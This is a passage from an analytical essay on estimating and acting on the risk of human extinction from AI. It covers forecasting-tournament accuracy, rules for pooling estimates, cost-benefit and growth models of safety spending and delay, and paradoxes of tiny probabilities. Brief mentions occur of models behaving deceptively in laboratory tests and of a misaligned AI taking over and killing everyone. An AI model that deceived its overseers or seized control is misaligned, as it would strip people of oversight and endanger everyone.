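Tetlock, who helped organise the tournament, recognised these limits before it began. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) warned that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to the subject, because feedback is slow and short-range substitutes for long-range questions are hard to find. The tournament therefore also rewarded people for predicting one another's answers. This method had produced good forecasts of the effects of Covid-19 policies, but it depends on people getting closer to the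 truth by working harder. Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that, with so little evidence, people in future tournaments will stay close to the medians already published.

### The 2025 accuracy study

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. These were shorter-range questions on subjects including AI, nuclear weapons, bioweapons and renewable energy. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, by the Forecasting Research Institute, which organised the tournament, reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own fields were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups were 0.18 standard deviations apart, which was not a statistically significant difference.

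Both groups underestimated AI. The table shows the average probability each group had assigned to the actual results on three benchmarks and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians.

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (questions from many academic subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
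| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

As a yes-or-no forecast, 2.3 percent for something that happened has a Brier score of 0.95, close to the worst possible.

The experts' forecasts on AI were more accurate, but they may not have understood it better. Experts also expected more from green technology than superforecasters did, and there they were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Perhaps experts simply expect more of the technologies they work on, which made their forecasts better on AI but worse on climate. Experts have not always forecast AI better, either. Grey and Segerie describe forecasting contests on AI benchmarks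 that the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt ran from 2021, in which skilled forecasters underestimated progress two years running. AI experts underestimated it even more.

In the tournament, superforecasters and experts both did far better than educated members of the public, but individually they failed to beat two simple rules: assume that nothing will change, or extend the current trend. These rules did well partly because many of the questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. A forecast of "no change" would also be correct about extinction every time until extinction happened.

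The study also found no meaningful correlation between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about long-range risks. The most accurate quarter of participants did not give consistently higher or lower estimates of the danger than the rest. So the study doesn't show whether to prefer the superforecasters' 0.38 percent or the experts' 3 percent.

The superforecasters were too slow to expect progress in AI, but correcting for that would probably raise their estimate only slightly. After the tournament, the organisers asked them to assume that artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with human-level abilities across most tasks, would exist by 2070. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, their median estimate of extinction from AI rose only to 1 percent. Most of their disagreement with more worried people must therefore be about what such an AI would do, which no benchmark in the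 study measured.

More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance and experts 9 percent. From the answer we will learn something about who understood the pace of AI, but much less about who was right about extinction.

### One figure for many different judgements

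Two people can give the same estimate of the chance of human extinction from AI and still disagree widely about how likely superintelligence is and how dangerous it would be. Suppose both put the chance of extinction at 15 percent. One thinks superintelligence has a 20 percent chance of arriving and a 75 percent chance of killing everyone if it does. The other is certain that it will arrive and gives it a 15 percent chance of killing everyone. If superintelligence did arrive, the first person's estimate would rise to 75 percent and the second's would stay at 15 percent.

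Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* makes a broader version of this objection. A person might know that some models behave deceptively in laboratory tests and that particular alignment methods fail in particular ways. To get from there to a 15 percent chance of extinction, they also have to judge how well safety methods will work on much stronger systems and how rival governments will react. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, researchers also had to combine different kinds of evidence, but they could compare their models' predictions with actual deaths. If someone had put the fatality rate at 10 percent instead of 1, hospital data would soon have exposed the mistake. No comparable data would correct someone who put the chance of extinction at 15 percent instead of 5.

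It can also be unclear how much human effort to prevent extinction an estimate is based on. A commenter on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay gave the example of an asteroid that people are sure they can deflect. The chance that it destroys humanity is close to zero only because they will deflect it, so the low number is no reason to cancel the mission. For an asteroid, one can estimate the risk if nobody did anything. There is no clear "do nothing" case for AI, since it exists only because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful.

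These are good reasons to ask for more than a number, but weaker reasons to refuse one, because publishing the separate steps of an estimate, as Carlsmith did, lets readers see which judgements went into the total. The Cosmos Institute itself wants researchers to make claims that experiments can refute, such as that a certain kind of training produces deceptive models. Those claims could serve as steps in an estimate, though somebody would still have to judge how to combine them.

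### What follows if nobody can trust the numbers

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should reject restrictions on AI development, which they think are likely to increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, objected in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, asking how they could know this. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is hard to say that a restriction would raise it.

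People who refuse to name a probability usually still imply one through their decisions. Someone who won't pay £10 to insure a £1,000 phone for a year is acting as if the chance of losing it were below about 1 percent. Similarly, a government that rejects a cheap precaution against extinction acts as if the risk were small or the precaution useless. But it might have another reason, such as a belief that the state shouldn't limit people's freedom on speculative grounds, so we can't always infer a government's view of the odds from its policy.

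Narayanan and Kapoor rely on such a principle. They say that people who want to restrict freedom must justify their probabilities, and they focus on reasons the estimates may be too high. For example, people who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in AI safety circles a high p(doom) can be a sign of commitment. They leave out the reasons the estimates may be too low, which they find less persuasive. It may be fair to put the burden of proof on people who want new laws, but doing so doesn't reduce the risk.

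In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander criticises inferring "it will be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He was answering the economist Tyler Cowen, who had argued that nobody can foresee the results of a radical new technology and that society should press ahead. Alexander imagines astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching Earth. Nobody would find it reassuring to have no idea what the ship was going to do.

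Past cases also can't establish that the risk is low. Humanity has survived every major invention since agriculture, which suggests a risk near zero. But Alexander replies that a more intelligent species replaced its predecessor at each step from australopithecus to modern humans, which suggests a risk near 100 percent. Both comparisons are based on real history, though the second simplifies it, and choosing between them requires an argument about whether AI is more like a past invention or a more intelligent species.

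Uncertainty doesn't make the risk high either. Alexander says that someone with no information about a claim should give it a 50 percent probability, but that nobody is in that position with AI. We know that most technologies don't destroy the world, and that AI is more likely to do so than a simple tool like a nutcracker. Anyone who distrusts a 25 percent estimate still needs arguments to decide whether to replace it with 2 percent or 60 percent.

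### Giving a range

Perhaps we shouldn't expect a single number. Philosophers call a credence imprecise when it is a range of probabilities that all fit the person's evidence. *Average probabilities, not log odds* starts with someone whose bets show such a range. If tickets paid £100 when some claim is true, this person would buy one for £1 and sell one for £10, but would do neither at any price in between. The probability they give the claim seems to lie between 1 and 10 percent.

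The essay has another explanation for the gap. A stranger who is eager to take the other side of a bet may know something, so a cautious person will refuse some bets that looked fair beforehand. On this view, anyone who still needs one number should average the probabilities they might end up with after learning what the stranger knows.

Alexander defends single numbers by arguing that a probability describes the balance between outcomes and doesn't have to describe how much anyone knows. A fair coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, and so does a coin bent in an unknown direction. This is correct for the first toss, but if that toss lands heads, the estimate for the bent coin should rise, to 67 percent if every degree of bias had seemed equally likely, while the estimate for the fair coin stays at 50 percent. Likewise, a person who says "25 percent" about AI could be ready to change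 their mind after one surprising result or be very hard to persuade, and a range gives some idea of which.

A range can also be enough to make a decision. Suppose a safety rule is worth adopting if the risk it addresses is above 1 percent. Someone whose range is 2 to 30 percent can support the rule without choosing a number. If their range is 0.1 to 30 percent, they will need another way to decide. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and would be helpful even if the risk were negligible. Englander replied that the policies should also be helpful if the risk is high, which is a fair point if Narayanan and Kapoor take the whole range seriously.

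The ends of a range need defending too. "Between 1 and 10 percent" excludes estimates of 0.1 and 25 percent, which many informed people hold, even though it sounds more modest than "5 percent".

### Combining different people's estimates

Someone with a firm estimate still has to decide how much weight to give people who disagree. Alexander put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 percent before he saw the tournament's results, in which every group's median was below 5 percent. He then lowered his estimate to between 20 and 25 percent and said he couldn't intuitively accept a lower one. Pooling rules combine several probabilities into one without relying on anyone's intuition about how far to move, but different rules can give very different answers.

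Suppose that five people give the same event 0.1, 1, 5, 25 and 90 percent. The median is 5 percent. The arithmetic mean, which is the ordinary average, is about 24 percent. A third rule, the geometric mean of odds, begins by turning each probability into odds. In this example they are 1:999, 1:99, 1:19, 1:3 and 9:1. Multiplying the five odds together and taking the fifth root gives

(1/999 × 1/99 × 1/19 × 1/3 × 9)^(1/5) ≈ 0.069,

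or odds of about 1 to 14, which is a probability of about 6.5 percent.

All three results are fair summaries of the same five opinions, but extreme answers affect them differently, as we can see by changing one answer at a time.

| Rule | Original five answers | Lowest becomes one in a million | Highest becomes 99.99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 6.5% | 1.7% | 22% |
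| Arithmetic mean | 24% | 24% | 26% |

If the most optimistic of five people lowers their estimate from one in a thousand to one in a million, the arithmetic mean barely changes, but the geometric mean of odds falls by almost three-quarters. If that person's estimate were exactly zero, the geometric mean would also be zero, whatever the other four thought.

*Average probabilities, not log odds* argues that the arithmetic mean gives the right answer when one expert has a sound model, the others add nothing, and nobody can tell which expert it is. Each of the five experts then has a one in five chance of having the sound model, so the overall probability is the average of their estimates. The arithmetic mean also keeps probabilities consistent. If three experts judge a three-horse race, each might give a different horse a 50 percent chance and the other two 25 percent each. The geometric mean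 of odds then gives every horse about 32.5 percent, which adds up to about 97.5 percent, although one of the horses has to win. The arithmetic mean gives each horse exactly a third.

Defenders of the geometric mean of odds point out that a careful forecaster needs strong evidence to give a very low or very high probability, and that the arithmetic mean discards much of that information. The geometric mean also gives the same result whether people update on a new fact before or after pooling their estimates, provided they all agree how strongly the fact counts. Commenters on the essay added that it does better on Metaculus, a public forecasting site. On roughly 850 resolved questions, its average Brier score was 0.116 (lower is better), compared with 0.121 for the median and 0.122 for the arithmetic mean. The differences are small, and the questions had answers that people could check.

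The median is safest when a few answers may be careless or dishonest, because it isn't affected by how extreme those answers are. One commenter imagined asking ten people about the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say one in 100 million and the tenth says one in ten. The arithmetic mean is about one in 100, which would make a cheap ticket look like an excellent investment, while the median is still one in 100 million.

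Another commenter kept the same numbers but changed the question to whether a person will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people see a long sequence and assume it is rare. The tenth looks it up and finds it in every known variant of the Covid-19 virus. The tenth person is right, and the median estimate is far too low. Nobody could distinguish this case from the lottery using the numbers alone. With AI, people disagree about whether those who say 90 percent are like the person who misjudged the lottery or the one who looked up the virus.

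Sometimes the right combined estimate is higher or lower than every expert's own estimate. Suppose everyone starts at 50 percent, and two experts each find separate evidence that lowers their estimate to 25 percent. Together, the two pieces of evidence should lower it to 10 percent. People who estimate the risk from AI have mostly read the same arguments and seen the same experiments, so it would be a mistake to combine their estimates this way.

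The median is probably the best rough summary of what a group thinks, especially when some answers may be jokes or typing errors. The arithmetic mean is better justified for a decision in which any one of the experts might have the right model. The five people in the example would then act on 24 percent, although three of them think the risk is 5 percent or less.

In the 2025 study, the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over a typical individual, because one person's mistakes partly cancelled out another's. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, dismisses all such exercises as "turning a bunch of baseless numbers into a single baseless number", which is too harsh for questions with known answers. But combining forecasts doesn't remove mistakes that everyone shares. Superforecasters and experts both expected AI to improve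 more slowly than it did, so no average of their forecasts could have been as high as the scores the models reached.

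## Expected value: turning a probability into a decision

Once people have settled on an estimate, they can use it to calculate an expected value, as the driver did with the parking fine. If the stakes are the lives of people now alive, the sum is

expected deaths = probability of extinction × number of people alive.

About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so a 25 percent chance of extinction means about 2 billion expected deaths. A 1 percent chance means 82 million, and a 0.1 percent chance means 8.2 million. An expected death toll is an average over many possible futures. With a 25 percent chance of extinction, everyone dies in a quarter of those futures, so the 2 billion figure is not a forecast of how many people will die.

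The first figure also counts the whole 25 percent as extinction, which Amodei did not. The expected toll is 410 million deaths if one in five of his bad futures ends in extinction, and 1.64 billion if four in five do. These totals leave out people who die in disasters that humanity survives. If the 25 percent is instead the chance of an AI takeover, and a takeover would kill about 51 percent of people on average, as Greenblatt's estimates imply, the expected toll is 0.25 × 0.51 × 8.2 billion, or about 1 billion deaths. Roughly half of those deaths come from takeovers that leave survivors.

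Counting deaths treats a child and a 90-year-old alike, although the child would lose far more years. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts the average remaining life expectancy of people now alive at 40 years. On that basis, a 25 percent chance of extinction in the near future reduces the average person's life expectancy by ten years, and a 1 percent chance reduces it by about five months.

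### When a precaution is worth its cost

The case for a measure depends on how much it lowers the risk. Lowering the chance of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point saves 8.2 million expected lives, whether the chance falls from 25 percent to 24.9 or from 1 percent to 0.9. Two people with very different estimates of the risk can therefore agree that a measure is worthwhile, as long as they agree on how much it lowers the risk.

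The starting risk does matter if a measure removes a fixed share of it. A safety test that prevents one in ten disasters saves 205 million expected lives if the risk is 25 percent, but 8.2 million if it is 1 percent.

To find the break-even point, let p be the risk without the measure, q the risk with it, L the loss if the disaster happens and C the cost of the measure. Doing nothing has an expected cost of pL, and taking the measure has an expected cost of qL + C. The measure is worth taking if the second is smaller, which means that

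(p − q) × L > C.

Comparing lives with money requires a dollar value for a life. American government agencies use about $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The figure describes what people will pay to avoid small risks of death, not a price at which anyone would agree to die. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1 in 10,000 chance of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

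At that value, lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point is worth $10,000 to each American. A measure that costs $1,000 per person must lower the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point to break even.

This arithmetic doesn't work for large risks. Removing a 25 percent risk would be worth $2.5 million per person, in a country that produces about $85,000 per person a year. People can't pay money they don't have, and each dollar is harder to give up when they have fewer left.

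### How much to spend on safety

Jones's model allows for this. A typical person divides their income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction, and cares only about their own remaining life. If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the best choice satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when safety spending rises by 1 percent. Jones measures the value of life in years of consumption. Average American consumption is about $56,000 a year, so a life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of consumption. With a deliberately low effectiveness of 0.01 and a 1 percent risk, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 0.01 × 180, or 0.018, which would justify spending about 1.8 percent of GDP.

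The full model gives much larger numbers. Its baseline is a 1 percent risk over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. The table shows the best annual spending under these assumptions and three variations, the last two as reported in Klement's *Preventing the Terminator scenario*.

| Assumptions | Best annual spending, as a share of GDP |
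|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Spending can remove at most a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| Future generations count too | 29.5% |

Putting a 25 percent risk into the same equation raises the baseline for the best level of spending only to about 48 percent of GDP. Spending rises only threefold for a 25-fold increase in risk because each extra dollar does less good and is a greater sacrifice for the people who give it up.

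The best amount to spend is zero if the risk over the decade is below about 0.24 percent. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent covers the whole period to 2100. Under these assumptions, someone who accepts that estimate and cares only about their own life would spend nothing unless most of the risk falls in the next ten years. But the model assumes that the first billion dollars is hardly more effective than the hundredth. If a few cheap measures would provide much of the benefit, some spending would be justified at far lower risks.

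Effectiveness is the weakest input, because nobody has measured how much a given amount of spending reduces the risk. When Jones tried a wide range of values for this and the other uncertain inputs, the optimal spending averaged more than 8 percent of GDP. He also notes that the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to limit a disease with a death rate of about 0.3 percent, though he doesn't claim this was the right amount.

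### What slower progress would cost

Money isn't the only cost of safety. A measure that delays AI also delays its benefits. If D is the value of those lost benefits, the break-even rule becomes

(p − q) × L > C + D.

Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent all these deaths, 62 million people, or 0.76 percent of the world's population, would die because of a one-year delay. The delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than 0.76 percentage points to save more lives than were lost. If AI would prevent only a tenth of the deaths, the threshold would be 0.076 points.

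If the expected benefits of AI are more modest, a much smaller reduction in extinction risk is enough to justify delay. The forecasters who compared deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria expected rapid AI progress to save about 1.15 million lives a year by 2050. Losing one year of that benefit would be worthwhile if the delay reduced extinction risk by 0.014 percentage points.

AI could also make people richer. Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks when people should continue developing AI for the sake of growth and when they should stop. Notes on a lecture he gave for Markus Academy (2023) explain the set-up. A planner chooses how many years to use AI. Each year raises consumption but adds to the risk of extinction, and the planner tries to make the following as large as possible:

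chance of survival × well-being from consumption.

Suppose AI raises growth to 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone each year. After 40 years, incomes would be about 50 times higher, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. People might accept that trade-off, according to a summary of Jones's results in *AI: The Double-Edged Sword of Progress*.

The planner keeps going as long as another year's growth adds more to expected well-being than another 1 percent risk takes away. As people get richer, they have more to lose, so at some point the planner stops. The planner should stop after 40 years if every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being and a year of life is initially worth six times a year's consumption. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the planner should stop after four and a half years, when the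 total risk is about 4 percent.

The example treats AI as the only source of growth. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, adds growth from other sources, which weakens the case for accepting a high risk because people would get richer anyway. But Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI also lowers death rates, because extra years of life directly offset the risk of losing years, while extra wealth matters less and less as people get richer.

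### The highest risk a planner would accept

Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate the highest p(doom) that a benevolent planner acting for all of humanity would accept in a single gamble. In their model, if AI never takes over, there is no risk from AI and consumption grows by 1.75 percent a year. If a well-aligned AI takes over, consumption grows by 30 percent a year. If a misaligned AI takes over, everyone dies immediately.

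Let W₀ be total future well-being without a takeover and W₁ the total under a well-aligned AI. The gamble is worthwhile if (1 − p) × W₁ is greater than W₀, so the highest acceptable risk is

p = 1 − W₀ / W₁.

The planner also discounts future well-being by 3 percent a year, so that the same benefit counts for less the later it comes.

The answer depends mostly on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At a risk aversion of 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. At 2, each doubling adds half as much as the last, so even unlimited wealth adds only twice as much as the first doubling. Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5 because most estimates based on people's behaviour are above 1.

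| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, Growiec and Prettner | Same calculation, with a year of life worth six years' consumption |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 59% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 16% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 8% |

Growiec and Prettner conclude that a realistic planner would avoid this kind of AI unless it was almost completely safe. But their very low figures come largely from the value they place on life. They measure consumption in multiples of a bare minimum, at which life is no better than death, and their results match a starting level about 47,000 times that minimum. With a risk aversion of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5 percent of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them. So AI could add almost nothing to their well-being, and a year of life would be worth more than 400 times a year's consumption.

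The last column replaces that value with the factor of six that fits Jones's example. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the highest acceptable risk rises from 0.28 percent to 16 percent. In both calculations, the planner would accept a 25 percent risk at a risk aversion of 1 but not at 1.5 or 2. The planner would accept a 5 percent risk at every level of risk aversion in the last column, but only at 1 in the original calculation.

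A lower discount rate can make a planner more or less willing to accept AI, depending on whether extinction would come immediately or later. At a risk aversion of 1, a patient planner who discounts the future by 1 percent a year would accept a 69 percent risk of immediate extinction, compared with 34 percent for one who discounts it by 5 percent, because the patient planner cares more about the centuries of wealth that follow if humanity survives. But if AI were certain to cause extinction later, the patient planner would accept it only if humanity had at least 85 years left, while the impatient one would require at least 30.

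Growiec and Prettner also calculate that, at a risk aversion of 1, people living under a well-aligned AI would give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year, forever, to avoid a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. Because consumption would be growing at 30 percent a year, this sacrifice would keep them only about seven years behind the level they would otherwise have reached. The result is weak evidence about how much people should pay out of today's incomes, for which Jones's spending model is a better guide.

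### Bostrom's case for accepting the risk

In Growiec and Prettner's model, AI makes people richer but doesn't help them live longer. Bostrom counts years of life instead, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that a successful superintelligence would cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. Life expectancy would then be about 1,400 years. If launching it has a probability x of killing everyone, people now alive can expect to live longer with it than without it if

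(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If AI added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the limit would be 33 percent. A 25 percent risk would still pass, because 0.75 × 60 is 45 years.

These sums compare launching superintelligence now with never launching it. In practice, people could also wait while safety research lowers the risk, though some of them would die in the meantime. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the delay that maximises the expected remaining years of people now alive:

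| Yearly fall in the risk, as a share of what remains | 5% risk at the start | 20% risk at the start | 50% risk at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 10% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |

Discounting the future strengthens the case for caution, because most of the 1,400 years are far away. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the 97 percent limit falls to about 44 percent. If the risk starts at 50 percent and research can't reduce it, this discounting changes the best choice from launching immediately to never launching.

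Bostrom favours moving quickly until the technology exists and then pausing for a few months or years before releasing it widely, because researchers can learn more about safety from the actual system than from earlier ones. He warns that a badly designed pause could move development to less careful countries or become permanent. People who are old, ill or poor have the most to gain from an early launch, so giving their interests extra weight shortens the best delay. He also says the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

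One of Bostrom's simplifications makes waiting look worse than it is. His model gives everyone the same constant death rate, about 1 in 40 a year, to match an average of 40 remaining years. In reality, only about 1 in 130 people die each year, because most people are far from old age. Suppose a ten-year delay would cut the risk from 25 to 10 percent. An immediate launch would give people a 75 percent chance of reaching the new era. In Bostrom's model, 22 percent of people would die during the delay, so waiting would lower that chance to 0.78 × 0.90, or 70 percent. At the actual death rate, about 8 percent would die, or slightly more as the group aged, so waiting would raise the chance to about 83 percent.

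A deeper objection is that people care about more than their own years of life. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström doubts that the average person would accept even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should have to agree before anyone takes such a risk, and he criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. He seems right, because a patient can accept the risk of surgery for herself, but whoever launches a superintelligence accepts the risk for everyone, including people who would have refused.

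In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom wrote that this perspective may be part of a more plausible view, but that he doesn't endorse it as a complete one. One commenter objected that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality. Another defended the perspective, arguing that most people show much more concern for living relatives than for distant descendants. Even if that's true, people can care less about their descendants and still care a great deal about whether there are any.

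### Counting future people

Bostrom's paper considers only people who already exist. Extinction would also prevent everyone who might have lived later, and including them changes the result far more than a better estimate of p(doom) could. If humanity would otherwise last another 10,000 years, with a steady population of 8.2 billion and 80-year lives, about a trillion more people would live. Lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point would then save about a billion expected lives instead of 8.2 million.

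Delay also becomes much easier to justify when future people count. A year's delay that leads to 62 million deaths would, on average, save as many lives as it loses if it lowered the risk by about 0.006 percentage points, compared with 0.76 when only people now alive count. Someone who thinks AI safety research makes slow but steady progress could support a long delay if they count future people and oppose it if they don't, without changing their mind about AI.

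Whether future people should count this way is a moral question. On one view, extinction harms the people it kills, but nobody is worse off for never having been born. On another, a future full of good lives is valuable whoever lives them. The second view can justify almost any sacrifice if the future is long enough. Some philosophers reject expected value when it depends on tiny probabilities of enormous stakes.

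Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that democratic governments can't base their policy on the second view, because it would justify extreme sacrifices by people now alive. They also think governments don't need it, since ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports spending much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline supports them, because it reaches 15.8 percent of GDP without giving any weight to future generations. But that argument is about spending. When the choice is whether to delay a technology that might save tens of millions of lives a year, leaving out future people can reverse the answer.

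## Very small probabilities of very large losses

In an expected-value calculation, large enough stakes can make up for any probability, however small. When the stakes include everyone who might ever live, this can lead people to give up something valuable for a benefit that will almost certainly never come. Philosophers disagree about whether that is a reason to abandon expected value, and about what should replace it.

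### Pascal's mugging

Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, imagines the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting a mugger who has forgotten to bring a gun. Pascal always maximises expected value, which he measures in happy days of life. The mugger claims magical powers and offers him extra happy days in return for his wallet, which is worth one happy day to him. Pascal thinks there is a one in 10 quadrillion chance that the mugger has these powers and would keep any promise, so the mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion days. The expected gain is

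1,000 quadrillion × (1 / 10 quadrillion) = 100 days,

for the price of one. Pascal can find no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, named the problem in 2007. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* describes his version, in which the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

Pascal could have kept his wallet if his credence had fallen faster than the mugger's promises grew, because then no offer would have tempted him. He does become more sceptical earlier in the conversation, when he gives the mugger a one in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the wallet's contents but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times as much, because the mugger probably doesn't have the money. Once the conversation turns to magic, though, he accepts the same probability for every promise. This solution only helps people whose credences happen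 to fall fast enough, and it doesn't explain what everyone else should do.

Balfour, in *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, replaces the mugger's magic with research on existential risk. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, and with a billion people alive at a time, about ten quadrillion people could live in that period. If they all count, lowering the risk of extinction by one in a quadrillion saves ten lives in expectation. Nobody could check whether a donation had such a small effect, so anyone raising money could claim that it did.

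### Reckless, timid or inconsistent

In decision theory, fanaticism means preferring a tiny chance of an enormous payoff to any certain moderate good. Maximizing expected value leads to fanaticism if there is no limit to how good an outcome can be. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative to maximizing expected value also has a serious drawback.

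They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years but has a 99.9 percent chance of working. That seems a good trade. The next ticket gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², or about 99.8 percent, and each later trade also multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is less than one in a billion trillion, and the person dies that night.

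Under a reckless theory, the whole series of trades is worth making. A timid theory implies that at least one trade is not, because at some point no increase in the payoff can make up for a tiny fall in probability. The only other possibility is an inconsistent ranking, in which each ticket is better than the one before but the last is no better than the first.

The same choice arises with losses. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of a sufficiently longer period. A timid person would at some point risk any amount of suffering rather than accept a slightly higher chance of much less. Beckstead and Thomas find this kind of timidity especially hard to defend, because extra years of misery don't seem to matter less as they add up.

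Rejecting one of the devil's trades is harder to justify than it may look. Suppose a project has a 10 percent chance of saving 1,000 people. An improved version saves 10,000 people instead, except that in one out of every 100 cases where the original would have worked, it saves 999. This is surely better. A second improvement raises the 10,000 to 100,000 and lowers the 999 to 998. After 1,000 such improvements, the project has a 9.9 percent chance of saving an unimaginably large number of people, and otherwise saves nobody. Anyone who accepted every improvement has given up a slightly higher probability for a vastly larger payoff, the kind of trade a timid theory must sometimes reject.

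Timid theories, many of which set an upper limit on value, can also favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas imagine a utopia whose historians report an equally happy past but can't quite rule out a conspiracy to hide past horrors. If the reports are true, the world is already close to the limit, and a modest benefit to everyone alive adds almost nothing. On such a theory, it can therefore be better to help a few people in a way that works only if the conspiracy theory is true.

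Recklessness also leads to paradoxes. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The game creates two happy lives if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value, so the total is infinite, and a reckless person prefers playing the game to any result it could produce. Kosonen's *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes how to exploit this preference. Suppose the person has a slightly better game, which always creates one extra life. After seeing the result, whatever it is, they would pay $100 to exchange it for a new play of the original game. If they foresee this, they will pay $50 beforehand to prevent the exchange, although they could have kept the better game for free by refusing every offer.

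Given such results, Schwitzgebel (2024), in *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks*, recommends doing without the theory when the values involved are huge, as people did for most of history. Tarsney (2026), in *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, argues that rational people may take a range of attitudes to extreme risks, as long as they avoid the most sweeping forms of fanaticism and of its opposite. Tarsney's position seems the most sensible, since every simple rule has serious drawbacks, but it gives little guidance to a person facing Balfour's mugger.

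### Wilkinson's defence and Monton's threshold

In *In defence of fanaticism*, Wilkinson accepts the reckless conclusion, at least for moral decisions. His main example is a donor who can give $2,000 to one of two charities. One would certainly use it to save one person from malaria. The other studies whether computers made of positronium, an exotic form of matter, might one day support infinitely many blissful lives. Wilkinson would rank the research higher even if the donation had only a one in 10^100 chance of making the difference. He would also rank it higher if the number of lives were finite but large enough.

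He admits that this clashes with his own intuition, but he doesn't trust intuitions about small probabilities. In one study he cites, many people considered an operation with a 1 percent chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, participants would pay nothing to insure against a 1 percent chance of a catastrophic loss. People may make the same mistake about AI and treat a 1 percent chance of extinction as no chance at all.

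Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism leads to odd rankings. Suppose someone would rather save 1,000 lives for certain than take a one in a million chance of saving any number of lives, however large. They might still pass up saving one life for certain to take a one in a million chance of saving enough people. In that case, multiplying all the payoffs by 1,000 reverses their preference, even though the choice has the same structure. If instead they wouldn't give up even the smallest certain good for such a chance, then somewhere between one in a million and certainty, a tiny difference in probability must count for more than any difference in value.

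Another problem with a limit on value is that it makes the worth of today's improvements depend on the past. The happier the ancient Egyptians were, the closer the world's total value already is to the limit, and the less an improvement today is worth. A donor might therefore have to study Egyptology before choosing a charity, which Wilkinson finds more absurd than fanaticism.

Others think the positronium example refutes any theory that favours the research. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation*, for instance, defends a moderate theory that sometimes prefers a sure thing to a gamble, however large the gamble's payoff. Monton's *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019) proposes treating very small probabilities as zero, whatever the stakes. People who maximise expected value do well on average over a long series of gambles, but a person lives only once and may never see the rare win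 that is supposed to make up for the losses.

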